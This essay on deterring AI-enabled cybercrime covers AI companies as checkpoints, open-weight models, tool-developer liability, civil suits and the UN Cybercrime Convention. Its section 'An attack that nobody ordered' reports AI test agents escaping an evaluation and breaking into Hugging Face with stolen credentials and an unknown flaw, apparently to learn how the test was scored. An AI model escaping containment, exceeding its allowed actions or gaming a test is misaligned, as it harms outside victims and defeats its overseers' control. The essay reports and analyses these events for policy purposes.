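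## Whom else can the law reach when AI supplies the skill?

Cybercriminals have always had to allow for the chance that a hired expert will turn down a job, quit halfway through or go to the police. One of Conti's programmers began asking why everyone was so secretive, and one of DarkMarket's administrators turned out to be an FBI agent. An AI model may refuse a request, but it won't quit later out of fear or give evidence in exchange for a shorter sentence. If anyone reports the user, it will probably have to be the company that runs the model.

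| What a hired expert can do | Closest equivalent when a model does the work | Effect on the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the job | The model refuses, or the company restricts who can use it | Attacks cost more |
| Quit | The company closes the account | Attacks stop until the offender finds another model |
| Inform the police | The company reports the user | Arrest becomes more likely |
| Testify | The company hands over its records | Conviction after an arrest becomes more likely |

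Refusals and closed accounts make crime harder, while reports and records give people a reason to fear it.

### AI companies as a checkpoint

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had responded to a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign by closing the attackers' accounts as it found them, warning the affected organizations and working with the authorities. By the time it responded, the hackers had already broken into a few targets. Anthropic's later decision to give Mythos Preview only to selected organizations was a much stricter control, because it kept everyone else out from the start.

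The evidence that such controls raise offenders' costs is only indirect. The forum users whom Hughes and colleagues studied were eager for "dark AI" chatbots, probably because ordinary models wouldn't help them with everything. But costs were still low in 2026. The hacker who allegedly broke into more than 100 companies spent about $5,000. Even if refusals and bans had tripled that, he would have spent only about $150 per company.

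Nobody seems to have measured how many people give up after a refusal or a ban. The booter vDOS offers a rough comparison. When PayPal closed accounts connected to it, few affected customers switched to bitcoin, but the business probably stayed profitable. AI account bans may similarly put off casual offenders while determined ones find another model.

The attacks on South Korean banks show how easily one offender can spread his work across several companies. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that the attacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller. Some of the Claude Code sessions ran on two other companies' models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, so the refusals Anthropic trained into its own model would not have applied. Each company might hold only part of the record, and none might have seen enough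 to recognize a bank robbery. If DeepSeek had checked its customer's identity, it might have learned only the reseller's name, so resellers would have to check their customers' identities too.

Reporting users to the police has a different problem, which is that criminals are rare. Suppose a company has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are criminals, and its detection system flags 90 percent of the criminals and 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 900 criminals and about 10,000 innocent people, so about 11 of every 12 people flagged would be innocent. Many of them would be security professionals, because their requests look most like an attacker's. The company could investigate each case before reporting it, but that would require skilled staff to read customers' private conversations.

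Companies and police may also disagree about when to close an offender's account. Closing it immediately limits the damage but alerts the offender, while leaving it open lets investigators collect evidence as the attacks continue. A report is of little use if the user lives in a safe haven, although the company can still close the account.

### Models that nobody supervises

None of this applies to an open-weight model on the offender's own machine. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that these models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a similar estimate in July. AISI estimated in February that the length of the tasks models can do doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of six to seven months means that open-weight models can handle tasks a bit over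 a third as long as the best closed ones can.

For many crimes that is enough. Epoch AI also reported that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 per release. Crowdfense's price for an attack on Chrome was far higher, at up to $3 million, but that was for a zero-day, which is worth much more than a flaw that is about to be fixed.

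Some of these models don't refuse such work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. British and American government researchers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also helped with attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A developer that trains its model to refuse still can't supervise copies that other people have downloaded and may have altered.

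Moonshot tried a different approach with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, which doubled the share of tasks it failed. But its predecessor had scored only 33 percent, so criminals who switched to the new model still gained far more than the removal took away. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and system administration, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

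Removing the material still has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because anyone who wants the missing knowledge has to add it back. But defenders who download the model also lose that knowledge.

Governments could forbid companies to release the weights of their most capable models. Such a ban would hurt hospitals, universities and security teams that need to keep their data on their own machines, and American or European laws can't easily bind a developer in Beijing. A ban also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that powerful hacking abilities can no longer be limited to well-meaning users. That seems right in the long term, but the debate isn't moot yet, because a six-month restriction gives defenders six months to use the better model to find and fix flaws. That delay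 helps the companies that install the fixes.

### The developer of ARTEX

The law could also target the people who make hacking tools such as ARTEX. Its developer, known only by the username Autumn-27, released it on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2026.

On October 8, one day after CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to the bank attacks, the developer announced that the project would become closed source because of misuse and that public releases and support would end. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reports that ARTEX's GitHub page then disappeared. The developer said ARTEX was meant to help organizations test their security and denied any responsibility for illegal use.

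The closure could not disable existing copies. Hundreds of servers were already running ARTEX, and the Seoul ringleader kept breaking into organizations until October 13. Without updates, the copies should gradually become less useful, unless someone else maintains them, as criminals did with Zeus after its source code leaked.

Under existing law, the maker of a tool like ARTEX faces fairly little legal risk. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, like Article 11 of the newer UN Convention against Cybercrime, requires countries to outlaw programs "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking offenses. The maker or distributor must also intend someone to use the program for such an offense, and both treaties protect authorized security testing. A prosecutor would have to show that ARTEX was mainly a criminal tool and that its developer intended someone to use it for crime. The developer's stated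 purpose is hard to disprove because companies do pay people to test their networks this way.

Some national laws require prosecutors to prove less. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply a hacking tool while believing that someone is likely to use it for an offense. Article 285 of China's Criminal Law covers supplying tools to people the supplier knows are breaking into computers, if the circumstances are serious. Before the publicity on October 7, the developer could plausibly have been unaware of any crimes. Under laws like these, anyone who kept releasing new versions after that would have had a much weaker excuse. The timing of the closure fits fear of prosecution, but it fits embarrassment equally well, and the developer mentioned no legal threat.

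Laws about tools probably deter people from advertising a product for crime and may persuade a developer to abandon one after a scandal, but they are unlikely to prevent the first release. Stricter laws would deter more people, but many of them would be working on cyber defense. Almost every popular security-testing tool has some criminal users, and its author knows it. If that knowledge were enough for a conviction, careful developers would stop publishing while anonymous ones continued. Azerbaijan has already narrowed the UN rule for itself. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, it will treat minor tool offenses as crimes only if they cause serious harm, with an exception for supplying things like stolen passwords.

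### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when AI agents running on them escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had told them to hack but not to leave the test or attack another company, KQED explains. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, and accessed five customer datasets.

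The evaluation organization METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own research.

A person who did this could go to prison. But hacking laws generally require someone who meant to get into a system without permission, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to attack Hugging Face. The law can't imprison the agents or deter them with threats, because an AI agent has no freedom or lawful income to lose. A developer can penalize unwanted behavior during training, but this is closer to repairing a machine than to punishment, and it happens only if the developer chooses to do it. The law therefore has to target the developer.

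Civil liability can do that by making the developer pay for the harm. A company that cares only about money will buy a safeguard when

B < r × d × L

where B is the cost of the safeguard, r is how much it reduces the chance of an incident, d is the chance that a court makes the company pay, and L is the amount it then pays. Suppose a $2 million safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $50 million incident from 10 percent to 2 percent. It prevents $4 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But if the company expects to pay for only 30 percent of such incidents, the safeguard saves it just $1.2 million, and it does without.

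A large AI company should be much easier to deter this way than a hacker. It has a known address and plenty of assets, and its executives can't move to a safe haven without abandoning the business. The chance of having to pay, d, can therefore be far higher than any chance of arrest discussed so far.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed safeguards during experiments and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with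 rights that the whole community shares.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be a fair complaint about California's choice of defendant, but it is a poor argument against liability, because if every lab has the problem, they all need a reason to fix it.

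California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the penalty would total about $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each misled user as a violation, and there were a million of them, the penalty would be $5 billion. The state has also asked the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, and either order could matter more than the penalty.

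California's suit may be too late to show how liability affects OpenAI's conduct, because the company announced changes before the state sued. In August, Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. A group of state attorneys general had written a letter by then, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it commercial reasons to reassure people.

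Liability could also encourage secrecy. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80-odd incidents. Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $1 million, and a concealed incident has a 25 percent chance of being discovered. Concealment then costs less on average unless the total penalty upon discovery exceeds $4 million. A liability law therefore needs a duty to report incidents, with a much heavier penalty for hiding them.

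This kind of lawsuit could also lead companies to test less. OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation of the abilities that outsiders most need to know about. A company that stopped running such tests would avoid these lawsuits but might release a dangerous model without realizing it. Courts could reduce that risk by penalizing poor containment instead of the testing itself, though judges would then have to decide how secure a test needs to be.

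### Heavier sentences for using AI

A simpler proposal is to punish criminals more if they use AI. In a February 2024 speech at Oxford, Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences for crimes that AI had made significantly more dangerous. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, a bill introduced in Congress in November 2025, would raise the maximum penalties for fraud committed with AI.

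Longer sentences for using AI would probably deter few people, since research on ordinary crime finds that added prison time has little effect when sentences are already long and arrest is unlikely. The penalty would also soon apply to nearly every offender, so courts would have to distinguish someone who let an agent break into 60 organizations from someone who asked a chatbot to correct his spelling. It would also give offenders more reason to delete the session records that help investigators.

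In *Future Crime*, Do and Selvadurai (2025) argue that cybercrime laws should have clear definitions and proportionate, consistent penalties. They warn that laws tied to a particular technology go out of date quickly. By those criteria, it is better to penalize the harm done than the tool used.

AI's largest effect is on the number of victims one person can attack, so sentences could depend more on that number. In the earlier example with a fixed punishment, a lone offender's 301st attack added only about $1,220 to the expected penalty. If the punishment rose by $5,000 per victim, the 301st attack would add about $6,000. Impatient offenders would respond less than these figures suggest, and offenders in countries that won't arrest them would have no reason to respond.

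### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN General Assembly adopted a treaty in December 2024 that might help with those countries. It requires members to outlaw hacking and related crimes, and sets rules for extradition and sharing electronic evidence. Russia first proposed it, and China, Iran and North Korea have also signed it. None of them has signed the Budapest Convention.

The UN Cybercrime Convention has no legal force yet. It needs 40 ratifications, and only three of its 96 signatories (Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam) had ratified it by early December 2026, according to Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026). After the signing ceremony in October 2025, the Global Initiative, a research network on organized crime, had expected that "it should not take long" to reach 40. The United States has not signed. The Budapest Convention, by comparison,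 had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

Even with the treaty in force, countries could still easily serve as safe havens. A country can refuse to extradite its own citizens if it submits the case to its own prosecutors, who may decide there isn't enough evidence. Vietnam will use the treaty as a basis for extradition only with countries that do the same. Russia plans to ratify with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. Hui and colleagues found that the Budapest Convention's effect on attacks depended on full cooperation.

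The treaty could still help police gather evidence. Korean police investigating the bank attacks may need records from Chinese companies, and the treaty would give them a formal way to request them. But South Korea had not signed it by the end of September, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

Critics worry more that governments will use the treaty too eagerly than that they will ignore it. A government could use the same channel to request a dissident's messages as it would a hacker's. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, point out that it will shape surveillance powers and cross-border access to private data, while governments still haven't agreed how much civil society groups can participate in overseeing it.

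Russia and China already want to add a protocol. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI, along with extremism, public disorder and offenses involving "historical content", and would expand electronic surveillance and undercover work online. China's would outlaw deliberately spreading false information with AI. It could also make companies that provide technical support, advertising or payment services liable if they knew or should have known that criminals were using those services. If courts counted a model as technical support, the "should have known" standard might give AI companies a strong reason to watch their customers. It would also encourage them to refuse anyone who looked suspicious and keep records that governments could demand for other purposes.

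The European Union wants evidence of a gap in the law before anyone writes new offenses, and Britain and New Zealand take similar positions. Norway objects to new offenses where technology doesn't materially change the nature, scale or impact of a crime. The 60 break-ins in Seoul suggest that AI has changed the scale of hacking. But breaking into a computer is already a crime under the convention, with or without AI, so a new offense would not make anyone easier to arrest. Diplomats will consider whether to begin negotiating a protocol in January 2027.
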